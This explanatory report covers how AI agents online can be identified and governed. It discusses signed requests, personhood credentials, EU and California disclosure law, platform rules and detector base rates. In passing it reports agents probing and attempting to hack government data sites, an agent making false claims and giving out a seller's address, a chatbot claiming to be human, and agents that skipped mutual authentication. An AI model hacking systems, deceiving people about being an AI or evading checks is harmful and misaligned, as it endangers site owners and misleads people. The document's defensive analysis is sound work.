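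Cable and colleagues vary their confidence with the evidence. They found three attempts to break into public data services and link two of them directly to the DseWiki agents, whose origin OpenAI had confirmed. One of these targeted a website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They do not make the same direct link for the third attempt, which targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library.

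On the day Cable and colleagues published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think the announcement probably covers the incident they had found, although they saw no sign that the attempt in their data had succeeded. If they are right, OpenAI's acknowledgment supports a link they had made without having any names.

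The evidence is weaker for earlier activity. Cable and colleagues are fairly confident about agent activity from March 6, when something tried several increasingly elaborate ways to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics. They are less sure about bursts of requests in November 2025 for Thai government data and theme park statistics, because those requests were simpler and a person with a short script could have produced them. The researchers also can't see private scans on urlquery.net, so the public record is incomplete.

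*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages at visitors' request. These records revealed further probing of government sites, including two failed hacking attempts. The researchers write that rogue agents "appear" to have been responsible. No developer has confirmed this, and without confirmation this kind of evidence can't support a stronger claim.

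Investigators can therefore find agents without a name to search for, but the unnamed agents they found had other distinctive habits. These agents repeated the same unusual task thousands of times in places that kept public records, and investigators could match some of them with agents whose developer had already come forward. An agent that posts a few ordinary messages a day on a busy forum shows none of these signs, and if it also runs on a rented server and uses an ordinary username, an outside investigator has almost nothing to search for.

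The known cases are a poor guide to undeclared agents in general. OpenAI's name appears in nearly all of them, but its agents often announced themselves, and investigators then searched for more agents like them. Agents from another developer or a private operator could be just as common and much harder to trace. Identifiers attached to an agent's actions would make attribution easier, but only when operators use them.

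For now, a site's own records matter most. A moderator who finds many strange posts can hide them immediately and still keep a copy of the text, with the times and network addresses. DseWiki's moderator had no reason to think the spam would interest anyone, and the researchers could read most of it three months later only because the software had saved it automatically.

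## Can agents or people prove what they are?

An AI agent can carry a digital signature that proves which service sent it, and a person can prove, without giving their name, that a trusted organisation has checked they are human. This evidence is much harder to fake than a writing style. But it is available only from those who choose to provide it, and it usually doesn't show who wrote a particular message.

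### Identifiers for agents

A name alone, like those the agents used on DseWiki, is weak evidence of who runs an agent. An agent identifier is information attached to an agent's actions that marks them as an agent's and may include who runs it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe three design choices: which of the agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a specific agent or only shows that some agent was involved. They also suggest an "agent card", which could describe the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it.

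*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session. The same model can behave very differently in two sessions if the users gave it different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of the sessions. The researchers compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which links a plane to its maintenance record.

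In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several others to help. If each new agent's identifier links to the agent that created it, and the phone company records the identifiers, the police can trace all the calls to one user. The researchers concede that the police could probably trace internet addresses instead, so identifiers might only save time. The scammer could also choose an AI provider that doesn't issue identifiers.

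Someone who receives an identifier needs to check that nobody altered it on the way, that the stated author issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Cryptography can help with all three checks, but the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the author.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that few carried evidence of what they were. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. Six identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would, and connected from home or local internet addresses. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

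### How an agent signs a web request

Web Bot Auth is a method for agents and other bots to sign the requests they send to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the technical rules. The agent's provider signs with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can have the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them.

1. The provider publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
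2. When the agent requests a page or submits a form, its software signs at least the name of the site it is contacting and the address of the public key. The signature also covers the time it was made, the time it expires and a code that identifies the key.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with a list of what it covers and the address of the key.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address, unless it has a saved copy.
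5. The site checks that the signature matches the key and the request, and that it hasn't expired.

The result of the check can be "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". "Unverified" means the site couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the provider's server was down. Meunier and Major advise sites not to treat this as either a pass or a failure.

A verified signature proves that somebody with a key published at a particular address signed the request. The site can then allow, slow down or block all requests signed with keys from that address. According to Meunier and Major, the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

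The minimum signature also doesn't cover the text of a message. A forum post is sent in the body of a request, and the signature covers the body only if the agent adds a digest, a short code calculated from the body. Otherwise, anyone who obtained a signed request could reuse its signature to post different text on the same site until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, and encrypted connections make requests hard to intercept. Even so, a forum that wants to hold an operator responsible for what its agent posts should ask for signatures that cover the text.

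In a chat, only the platform sees the signature, so other members learn about it only if the platform labels the account or message.

### Adoption in late 2026

Websites have had tools for checking signatures for some time. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, added Web Bot Auth to its web firewall in November 2025 and lets verified agents through automatically (AWS, 2025). Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes a similar service that lets each customer choose whether to allow, delay, challenge or block verified bots.

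Agents have been slower to sign. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some requests from Google's agent carry a signature, and recommends that sites continue to check internet addresses and browser labels. Meta began signing some requests from Muse, the agent in the Marketplace case, around October 12, 2026, without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome noticed the change, and that few Muse requests carried a signature at the end of October.

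The standard is also still a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The version dated September 1, 2026 expires on March 5, 2027. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish an agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate, much like the agent card proposed in 2024.

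Even if a standard were fully adopted, a signature would identify the agent service but not the user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how this leaves sites unable to see the person an agent acts for. If one of a service's million users has an agent post spam, the site may have to either tolerate the spam or block all of the service's users.

*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. If an agent service sent every site the same ID for a user, the sites could compare records and follow that user across the web. Sending each site a different ID would prevent this tracking.

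### From identity to permission

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that an identity system can identify a website's visitors but can't determine whether the site should let them in. In the Muse case, a valid signature from Meta would not have shown Marketplace whether Matt Robb had agreed to sell his keyboard for 10 dollars.

A signed credential can show who authorized an agent and what it may do. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who signs a credential that lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. A trading site can check her signature, the amount and the time. The credential expires at the second set time, so Alice doesn't have to cancel it.

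Google and Visa have built systems like this for payments. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed "mandate", ties it to the contents of a particular transaction and returns a receipt. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants check which agent they are dealing with.

Ordinary software should make these checks, rather than the agent's language model. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents could authenticate each other but occasionally agreed not to. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a safer design, in which a separate program holds the user's passwords, checks each request against the permission and carries it out. Because the agent never has the passwords, an attacker who hijacks it can't make it reveal them.

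### Know Your Agent

Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, combines identity and permission in one procedure. Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, wrote it in August 2026 for the leaders of public services and established businesses. A service would run three checks on every request with serious consequences:

1. **Who sent this?** The service checks the operator's digital signature.
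2. **What did the person allow?** It checks that the permission covers this exact action and that the person hasn't cancelled it or let it expire.
3. **Is it within the service's own limits?** These include spending caps, a list of allowed actions, and a fresh "are you sure?" to the person before anything unusual or irreversible.

If the request passes every check, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt, so they can see what the agent did, stop it or challenge the result. Otherwise, the service refuses and gives a reason.

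Marketplace could have handled the keyboard sale this way. Meta's signature would have passed. The sale would have failed the price check if Robb's permission had set a minimum of 15 dollars. If Marketplace had required confirmation before an agent gave out a home address, it would have asked Robb before the buyer set off. Robb learned of the sale when the buyer arrived, but with a receipt he would have known much earlier.

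Loosemore's rule for the signature check is "No signature, no entry." This works at an entrance built for agents, but many agents work inside their user's own browser or app, where a service can detect only a logged-in customer. Loosemore therefore treats a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a human took the action. For these agents, the service has to rely on the limits, confirmations and receipts, which also protect it when a signed agent has been hijacked.

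The procedure is a proposal, and Loosemore presents no trial of all its parts together. He considers the early payment systems evidence that it can work for purchases, but he doesn't know whether it will suit benefits, health care or housing. A permission to buy something can specify the price and the seller, but it is harder to write down in advance everything an agent may say when arguing for a housing repair.

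### Proving personhood without a name

The other approach is to have people prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person but reveals nothing else about them. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and the system must prevent anyone from linking that person's activity on different sites, even if the issuer and the sites work together.

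The proposal assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break well-designed cryptography. An issuer therefore relies at some point on a physical check, such as an in-person visit or a passport that required one. It also needs a way to replace its cryptography if a person or an AI system finds a weakness in it.

Adler and colleagues leave the exact method open. In one common design, a woman called Ana could join a forum like this:

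1. Ana shows her passport to an issuer, which checks that it hasn't already given her a credential. Her phone stores the new credential, which contains a secret number.
2. When she joins the forum, her phone combines the secret number with the forum's name to calculate a code. The same two inputs always give the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the secret.
3. The phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. Here it proves that the code comes from a valid credential, without showing which one.
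4. If Ana tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same code and the forum can refuse. On a dating site it produces a different code, so the two sites can't match her accounts.

A forum can check a credential without learning the holder's name, and a person it bans can't return with the same credential. Limiting each person to one credential would make large fleets of accounts much harder to build. If each of Moltbook's roughly 17,000 owners had been one person with one credential, and Moltbook had allowed one agent per credential, they could have registered only about 17,000 agents instead of 1.5 million.

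An agent can also use a credential. On an anonymous marketplace, for example, it could show that a real person is responsible for it without naming them. If the agent caused harm and its owner did nothing, the marketplace could suspend the owner's right to use agents there.

Several existing systems resemble the proposal. The largest that Adler and colleagues mention is World ID, from the Worldcoin project, which scans people's irises and had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand. British Columbia's government issues a "Person Credential". Adler and colleagues did not assess whether existing systems met their two requirements.

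The paper states that it endorses no particular system, but two of its three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, which sells the kind of AI that creates the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also has a stake in one possible solution, World ID, having co-founded the company that led its development.

### X's liveness check

A liveness check tests whether a living person is present now. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the social network X had introduced one by October 8, 2026. X requires it only for accounts that its systems flag as possible bots based on their activity. The user has to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition. X also planned to accept a hand wave in front of the camera.

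Hutchinson was writing when the check was new and gives no figures for how many agents or people failed it. The check can stop only the agents that are selected for testing, and an agent that posts at a moderate pace might never be selected. If X suspected 30% of agents and the check stopped 90% of those, it would stop 27% of all agents.

The methods also prove different things. Face ID confirms that someone whose face is registered on the device is present, but one person could use the same device to pass the check for many accounts. A selfie video gives X more to examine, but AI can produce one. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could imitate the poses and head movements that identity checks ask for, and a hand wave seems no harder to imitate. None of these methods by itself shows that the account is the person's only one.

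X also requires contributors to Community Notes, its fact-checking feature, to have a unique phone number, and Elon Musk gave bots as one reason for introducing paid subscriptions. But people can obtain many phone numbers, and a fee deters poorer users more than profitable scammers. A liveness check is free for the user and at least requires a response from a person or a convincing imitation of one.

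### What missing evidence means

Most web requests have no signature. Meunier and Major write that a site's operator learns nothing from a missing signature about whether the sender is a person, a bot or someone trying to hide. This is nearly true while few agents sign. If agents run 100 of a forum's 1,000 accounts and sign requests from five of them, they run 95 of the 995 accounts without a signature, or 9.5%, compared with 10% of all accounts.

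Adler and colleagues are more willing to draw conclusions from missing evidence. They cite a result from economics that if honest parties can easily prove something in their favour, most will, so others will start to distrust anyone who doesn't. By this reasoning, people would eventually suspect that an agent without a credential has an untrustworthy owner.

The two positions are compatible because they describe different levels of adoption. The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose again that agents run 100 of the 1,000 accounts, and that none of those 100 has a personhood credential.

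| Share of people who show a credential | People without one | Agents without one | Chance that an account without one is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 100 | 11% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

A missing credential is weak evidence that an account is an agent until almost everyone has one. Even if 95% of people had credentials, a forum with 900 people and 100 agents that banned every account without one would ban 45 people along with the agents. Chan and colleagues recommend that services keep admitting AI systems without identifiers, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. The same policy seems sensible for people without credentials, at least where the worst an account can do is post a bad message.

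### Handing over a verified account

A valid credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that the person is writing now. Someone can verify a dating profile and then have an agent write all the messages, which would make it a mixed account like Robb's. If 20 of the forum's 100 agents used accounts that people had verified for them, and 95% of the human members had credentials, agents would run 20 of the 875 verified accounts. That is about 2%, much lower than the 10% of all accounts that agents run, but a member talking to one of those 20 would be wrongly confident that a person was writing.

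Adler and colleagues accept this but reply that credentials limit the scale of deception by reducing the number of accounts an operator can control. A scammer with one verified profile can do less damage than one with a thousand. They also acknowledge that a dating site that wants to ban agents from verified accounts would still need to look for signs of AI, such as activity at all hours.

Repeated checks would help only a little. If X sent a liveness check every month, the owner of a mixed account could spend a few seconds on each one and let the agent do everything else. A check just before an important action is more useful because it at least gives the person a chance to notice what the agent is about to do.

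### Objections and replies

People may not believe that a credential protects their privacy, and could become afraid to speak freely. Proponents answer that the design prevents linking, so even the issuer couldn't track someone through the credential. This holds only if the issuer and the sites follow the design, and most users can't check the cryptography. A dishonest site could also ask for a photo of a passport and pretend that the credential requires it. Sites can still track people in other ways, for example by recognising their browser.

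Agent identifiers carry a similar risk. If people delegate more of their lives to agents, logs of the agents' activity will reveal more about their owners. Chan and colleagues suggest showing each party only the details it needs, and revealing the user's identity only in high-stakes uses. They also warn that an attacker could present someone else's identifier and cause a false accusation, so investigators shouldn't treat an identifier as conclusive.

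The strongest objection to making credentials compulsory is that it would shut many people out. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They reply that issuers can accept other kinds of evidence and that sites can make credentials optional. Some people might gain access to services that currently demand an official identity. But even when credentials are optional, a site that gives verified accounts more visibility puts unverified users at a disadvantage.

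People who run agents on their own computers could be shut out if sites accepted only agents from large providers. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. Web Bot Auth partly solves the problem, since anyone who can publish a key at a web address can sign their agent's requests. But this also lets a dishonest operator abandon an address with a bad reputation and start again with a new one. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed Web Bot Auth for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

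Central control is harder to avoid. An issuer could refuse credentials to dissidents or secretly create false ones, and a large platform could decide which issuers count. Adler and colleagues propose independent audits, public code and several competing issuers. But a person could then get a credential from each issuer, so a forum that accepts five issuers may have to tolerate five accounts per person, though this is still far fewer than Moltbook allowed.

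People may sell or lend their credentials, and criminals may steal them. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if credentials have no usage limits, with workers verifying accounts and then handing them to bots. They propose limiting the use of each credential, setting expiry dates and regularly checking that the original holder still has it. A seller also risks a ban from every service where the buyer misbehaves.

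These measures make fraud more expensive but not impossible. If people sold their credentials for $50 each, 1,000 verified accounts would cost an operator $50,000. That would make most spam unprofitable, but it might not stop a government trying to influence an election. Verified accounts could also make such a campaign more convincing, because readers would have reason to believe that 1,000 different people were speaking.

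## What do laws and platform rules require?

Since August 2, 2026, companies that offer AI agents in the European Union have had to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. California's bot law is narrower and covers only deception meant to make a sale or sway a vote. Neither law clearly obliges a private person to reveal that an agent is writing from their account, but some platforms ban the practice. These rules also bind operators who would not voluntarily sign a request or show a credential, though someone still has to notice and prove a breach.

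### The EU's disclosure duty

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the article's current wording.

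The Act calls an organisation that uses such a system a deployer, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. A shop that installs a ready-made chatbot therefore depends on the chatbot's maker to include the notice. If the shop modifies the chatbot and puts it into service under its own name, it also becomes a provider. Deployers must, however, label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

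The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission reads the article. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. For agents, the Commission expects the following:

- An agent discloses that it is an AI system and names the person it acts for.
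- If the provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, it builds the agent to disclose itself whenever that is reasonably likely.
- The notice comes no later than the first interaction, and each new person gets one. A single prominent notice is usually enough, but health advice, financial advice and AI companions are likely to need reminders.
- The agent also discloses what it is whenever somebody asks, or seems to be confused about it.

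A line in the terms of use, the word "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI doesn't count as notice. Neither does a machine-readable mark that people can't see, so an agent that signs its web requests would still need a visible notice.

Two of these expectations go further than the article itself. The article requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, but it doesn't mention the person behind the agent. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* also notes that the Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the Commission includes any agent capable of doing so in the course of its work.

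The agents on DseWiki show why this could matter. OpenAI had meant them only to read the internet, though they were able to write to people. They were also writing mainly for one another, and the Commission excludes machine-to-machine exchanges that aren't meant to reach a person. In any case, they stopped a month before the duty began.

### Exceptions

A provider can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that the other party is an AI. To judge this, the provider has to consider everyone likely to encounter the system, including people it wasn't designed for, and ask whether an average member of that audience would realise it is an AI.

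The European Commission accepts the exception only where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game both qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website doesn't. Providers can't rely on the exception if their system can be used by children, elderly people or others who may find it harder to recognise AI. An agent in an ordinary forum or chat should almost never qualify, since most people there couldn't reliably recognise it.

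The duty also covers only direct interaction with an AI. If a customer service worker asks a chatbot for a draft, reviews it properly and sends it, the customer is interacting with the worker, not the chatbot. But the Commission warns providers not to avoid the duty by arguing that a person could have stepped in. If a service mixes AI and human replies, it must disclose the AI replies unless a person reviewed and sent them.

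The law also allows some undeclared agents. Police may use an undercover AI agent if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards. Researchers who build a system solely to test whether people can tell it from a human don't have to disclose that it is an AI. They still have to follow research ethics rules, which were the main issue in the r/changemyview experiment.

### The 2026 amendment

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act. It entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it didn't delay the disclosure duty in Article 50(1), which took effect on August 2 for all agents, including those already on the market.

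The amendment rewrote only one paragraph of Article 50, which concerns codes of practice for marking and labelling AI content. A new transitional rule gave providers extra time to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026. These marks could eventually help a forum check a suspicious post, if they remain when someone copies the text.

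The amendment also made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for two groups of systems: those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the very large online platforms that the EU regulates separately. The AI Office will therefore supervise most of large AI companies' own agents, while national authorities supervise smaller companies that build agents on somebody else's model.

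### California's bot law

California passed its bot law in 2018, when bots mostly followed scripts. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* gives the text. The law applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California.
2. They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
3. Their purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
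4. They do so to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election.

Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable under this law. The law does not cover an agent that poses as a human to win an argument or make a friend, because neither involves a sale or a vote.

The definition of a bot also excludes many accounts that a person and an agent share. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) quotes the statute, which defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the work of a person. An account whose owner writes half the messages and leaves the rest to an agent probably isn't a bot under this definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes the existing definition differently, as an account designed to mimic a person's, which would cover more accounts.

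The ban applies to public-facing websites and apps of any size, according to a bill text published by CalMatters, even though the law defines an "online platform" as one with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. The law does not require platforms to look for bots.

According to Perkins Coie, private individuals can't sue under the bot law, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. That would hardly justify investigating a single conversation, but if each deceptive conversation counted as a violation, 1,000 of them could cost an operator up to $2.5 million.

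In 2025, Assembly Member Lori Wilson proposed dropping the intent test. Her bill, AB 410, would have required every bot to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked. The Assembly committee's analysis cites a Bland AI customer service agent that testers easily got to claim it was human. The committee's amendments put these duties on the person using the bot. The California Legislature's record for *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) shows that a later committee held the bill on August 29, 2025, so the narrower law remained.

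Some newer state laws also apply regardless of intent, but mainly to businesses. Maine's 2025 law bars a business from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think they are dealing with a human, unless the business clearly tells them otherwise. Utah's law, as revised in 2025, generally requires a business to disclose that it uses AI only if the customer clearly asks, but licensed professionals must disclose it unasked in high-risk conversations. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a notice if a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a person, and lets injured users sue.

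### A private person's agent

Matt Robb, whose Muse agent sold a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, lives in Toronto, so neither the EU's law nor California's governed the sale. If he and the buyer had lived in the EU, Meta would have had to design Muse to tell the buyer that an AI was writing. On the Commission's reading, Muse would also have had to disclose that it was acting for Robb. Article 50(1) applies to the company that provides the AI, so Robb himself would have owed the buyer nothing under it.

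California's law would probably not have applied even if the buyer had lived there. Robb's account also had a human user, and although he had asked for "human" messages, he is not known to have planned to deceive the buyer about their content. He had not known about the false message about being home.

The EU position is less clear for someone who runs OpenClaw at home. Free, open-source AI systems also have to meet Article 50, but the European Commission exempts providers of open-source components that aren't themselves AI systems. OpenClaw could count as a component because it needs a separate language model, or as a system because people install it as a complete assistant.

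If OpenClaw is only a component, the person who connects it to a model may be the provider of the resulting agent. The AI Act's exemption for purely personal activity wouldn't help them, because it covers only deployers. The Commission gives an example of a provider that builds a chatbot for its own use, but that provider is a company or a public authority, so a hobbyist can't tell from it whether the duty applies to them.

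Users can also remove a notice, for example by editing OpenClaw's identity file. The Commission holds providers responsible for a system as they placed it on the market, so a provider could argue that it isn't responsible for changes users make afterwards.

### Platform rules

A platform can go further than the law and forbid software from running an ordinary account. As of 2025, Discord banned "self-bots", which are user accounts run by a program, but let programs post through separate bot accounts, which it tagged. WhatsApp's terms prohibited automatic messaging from ordinary accounts, so the freeCodeCamp tutorial's method of linking an agent to a personal number may break them.

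Other platforms focused on how bots behave or describe themselves. X required the operator of a bot account to state what the account was and who was responsible for it. Bluesky asked bots to interact only with people who had tagged them. Telegram labelled its bot accounts and didn't let them start conversations, but it let business users connect a bot that answered chats in their name.

Businesses now have an easier official way to set up AI agents on WhatsApp. *Meta adds simplified third-party AI support to WhatsApp* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool from September that connects an outside AI system to WhatsApp's business platform. A company can describe the agent it wants in ordinary language, and the AI system works out the steps to create it. As more business accounts use agents, it will become more important for customers to see a label telling them whether they are messaging a person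 or an agent.

A ban has little effect if the platform can't detect violations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2024 study by Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues, who tested the bot policies of major social networks. They easily created accounts run by bots built on models like ChatGPT, and the platforms neither detected nor removed them. The study doesn't show what share of all bots the platforms caught.

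### The German Wikipedia vote

Wikipedia's bot approval covers automated editing. In February 2026, the German-language edition's community also adopted a complete ban on text that language models had generated or edited. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* reports that 208 editors voted for the ban and 108 against, a majority of about 66%.

Under the rule, contributors are expected to "write their own encyclopedic texts". Someone who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT breaks the rule even if they operate the account themselves. A bot that repairs dead links with a fixed script does not break it. Editors may use AI to find errors, and they may use machine translation if they carefully check the text and its references.

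A separate policy lets volunteers delete an article without the usual discussion if it is recognisably AI-written and no person has reviewed it. They can do the same if its sources are implausible, clearly invented or wrongly attributed. Volunteers look for such articles by checking references and book numbers (ISBNs), and automatic filters flag edits that probably came from a chatbot.

An invented source is good evidence because people can confirm that it is invented without deciding who wrote the text. The last digit of a modern ISBN is calculated from the others, so a random 13-digit number has a one in ten chance of ending in the right digit. Even if it does, a library catalogue will usually show that the number belongs to no book or to the wrong one.

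This method finds careless use of AI. If an editor corrects a chatbot's draft and replaces its references with real ones, the result still breaks the ban but contains no obvious proof. A text detector might recognise the prose, but the German community would first need to measure how often it wrongly flags human-written German articles.

Other Wikipedia communities have chosen differently. Since April 2025, Korean editors have used an AI tool called WikiVault to translate and draft articles. The Greenlandic edition has shut down after receiving a large and growing number of incorrect AI-assisted translations. Editors who work in several languages therefore have to check each edition's rules.

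### Signal's screen block

The encrypted messaging app Signal has tried to keep AI assistants out of private conversations rather than make them identify themselves. In November 2026, it updated its iPhone and Android apps to stop assistants from capturing Signal's screen. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) explains that over the past year, Google and Apple have added features that can read what other apps display. If one person in a chat uses such a feature, the assistant may see everyone else's messages. The block is on by default once people update the app.

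In 2025, Signal blocked screenshots on Windows 11 because Microsoft's Recall feature could store images of private chats. Signal said the setting protects only the computer it runs on, and its *Screen Security* adds that users can't prevent the other person in a chat from taking a screenshot on their own device. Signal let users turn the block off because it could interfere with screen readers and magnifiers.

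A group chat therefore depends on every member's settings. If 95% of users leave the block on, independently of one another, the chance that everyone in a group of ten has it on is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Someone can also photograph the screen with another phone and give the picture to an assistant.

A screen block doesn't stop an agent that reads messages directly from the account. An owner who links OpenClaw to their Signal account gives it access to the whole conversation, and the other members would see no difference.

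### How often agents disclose

The best available figures on disclosure describe products and models from before August 2026, so they can't show whether the EU's disclosure duty has changed anything. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documentation of default disclosure for most of the agents it examined. But an agent's documentation may not match its behavior, because a company may build in a notice without documenting it, or document one that doesn't always appear.

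*RealityTest* measured only how models behave when asked directly whether they are AI. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent that denies being an AI when asked would fall short of Article 50. But the article applies to finished systems, not to the models inside them, so a low score doesn't prove a breach. The company that builds a product on the model could add a notice that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

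A fixed label is also easier to verify than a model's honesty. If an agent's messaging software adds "Sent by an AI agent for Anna" to every first message, no persona or instruction given to the model can remove it. Researchers could then measure compliance by counting the labels on messages from a sample of commercial agents, which neither study did.

### Proving a breach

Each rule requires different evidence, and the person who receives a message often has only part of it.

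| Rule | Evidence of a breach | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| EU disclosure duty | An agent deals with a person and no notice appears | Anyone who tests the product; regulators, from the provider's records |
| California's bot law | An undisclosed bot, plus instructions or plans that show intent to deceive | The operator and the AI provider; the attorney general in an investigation |
| Platform ban on automated personal accounts | Connection records or timing that a person couldn't produce | The platform; other users see only the timing |
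| German Wikipedia's ban on AI text | Invented references, or an editor's admission | Any reader |

Under the EU rule, a buyer can show that a message carried no notice but usually can't show that an agent wrote it. A regulator, journalist or rival company could avoid this problem by installing a commercial agent, having it write to test accounts and checking for the notice. This test works for products on the market, but not for an agent somebody has built or altered at home.

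A person who suspects a breach can complain to the authorities without proving it first. Under the amended Act, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and demand access to its AI system. It can also order the company to keep data, such as chat logs that might otherwise be deleted. The process may be slow, because the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act on a case referred by a national authority.

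The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros could be fined at most 60,000 euros. The AI Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it refuses an inspection or ignores an order. For a company with an annual turnover of 10 billion euros, that is about 1.4 million euros a day, which would exceed the maximum fine of 300 million euros after 219 days.

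## How should a protocol act on an uncertain result?

When few accounts belong to agents, even a good test flags more people than agents. A single flag should therefore lead only to mild steps that a moderator can easily reverse, and moderators should remove an account only when several different kinds of evidence suggest it belongs to an agent. For payments and other actions that are hard to undo, a service can often check the action itself without deciding whether a person or an agent is taking it.

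### What a flag means when agents are rare

Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts and agents run 1% of them. Its test flags 95% of the agent accounts and 5% of the human accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| People | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All accounts | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are right. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) works through the same numbers for student essays and adds that if AI had written half the essays, 95% of the same test's flags would be right. A forum therefore can't assume that flags will be as reliable on its own site as they were where agents were more common.

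A pass is more dependable, since agents run only five (0.05%) of the 9,410 accounts that pass. But this is mostly because agents are rare. Even before screening, an account picked at random had a 99% chance of belonging to a person.

A percentage from a detector doesn't remove the uncertainty. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be the share of sentences that look like AI writing, a rank within some collection of texts, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. Even a properly calibrated probability holds only where AI-generated text is about as common as it was in the calibration data.

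Schnell also separates the steps between a score and an accusation. A text may resemble AI writing without AI having produced it. Even if AI did produce it, that doesn't show what a particular person did or whether they broke a rule. At most, a detector can help establish that the text resembles AI writing and that AI produced it.

### Adding a second test

*Bayes' Theorem under Conditional Independence* (2020) explains that Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, also covers a second test. The calculation is easiest with odds. Before any test, the odds that an account belongs to an agent are 1 to 99. A flag is 19 times as likely for an agent as for a person (95% divided by 5%), so it raises the odds to 19 to 99, which is the 16% above. A flag from a second, independent test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 99, or about 78%.

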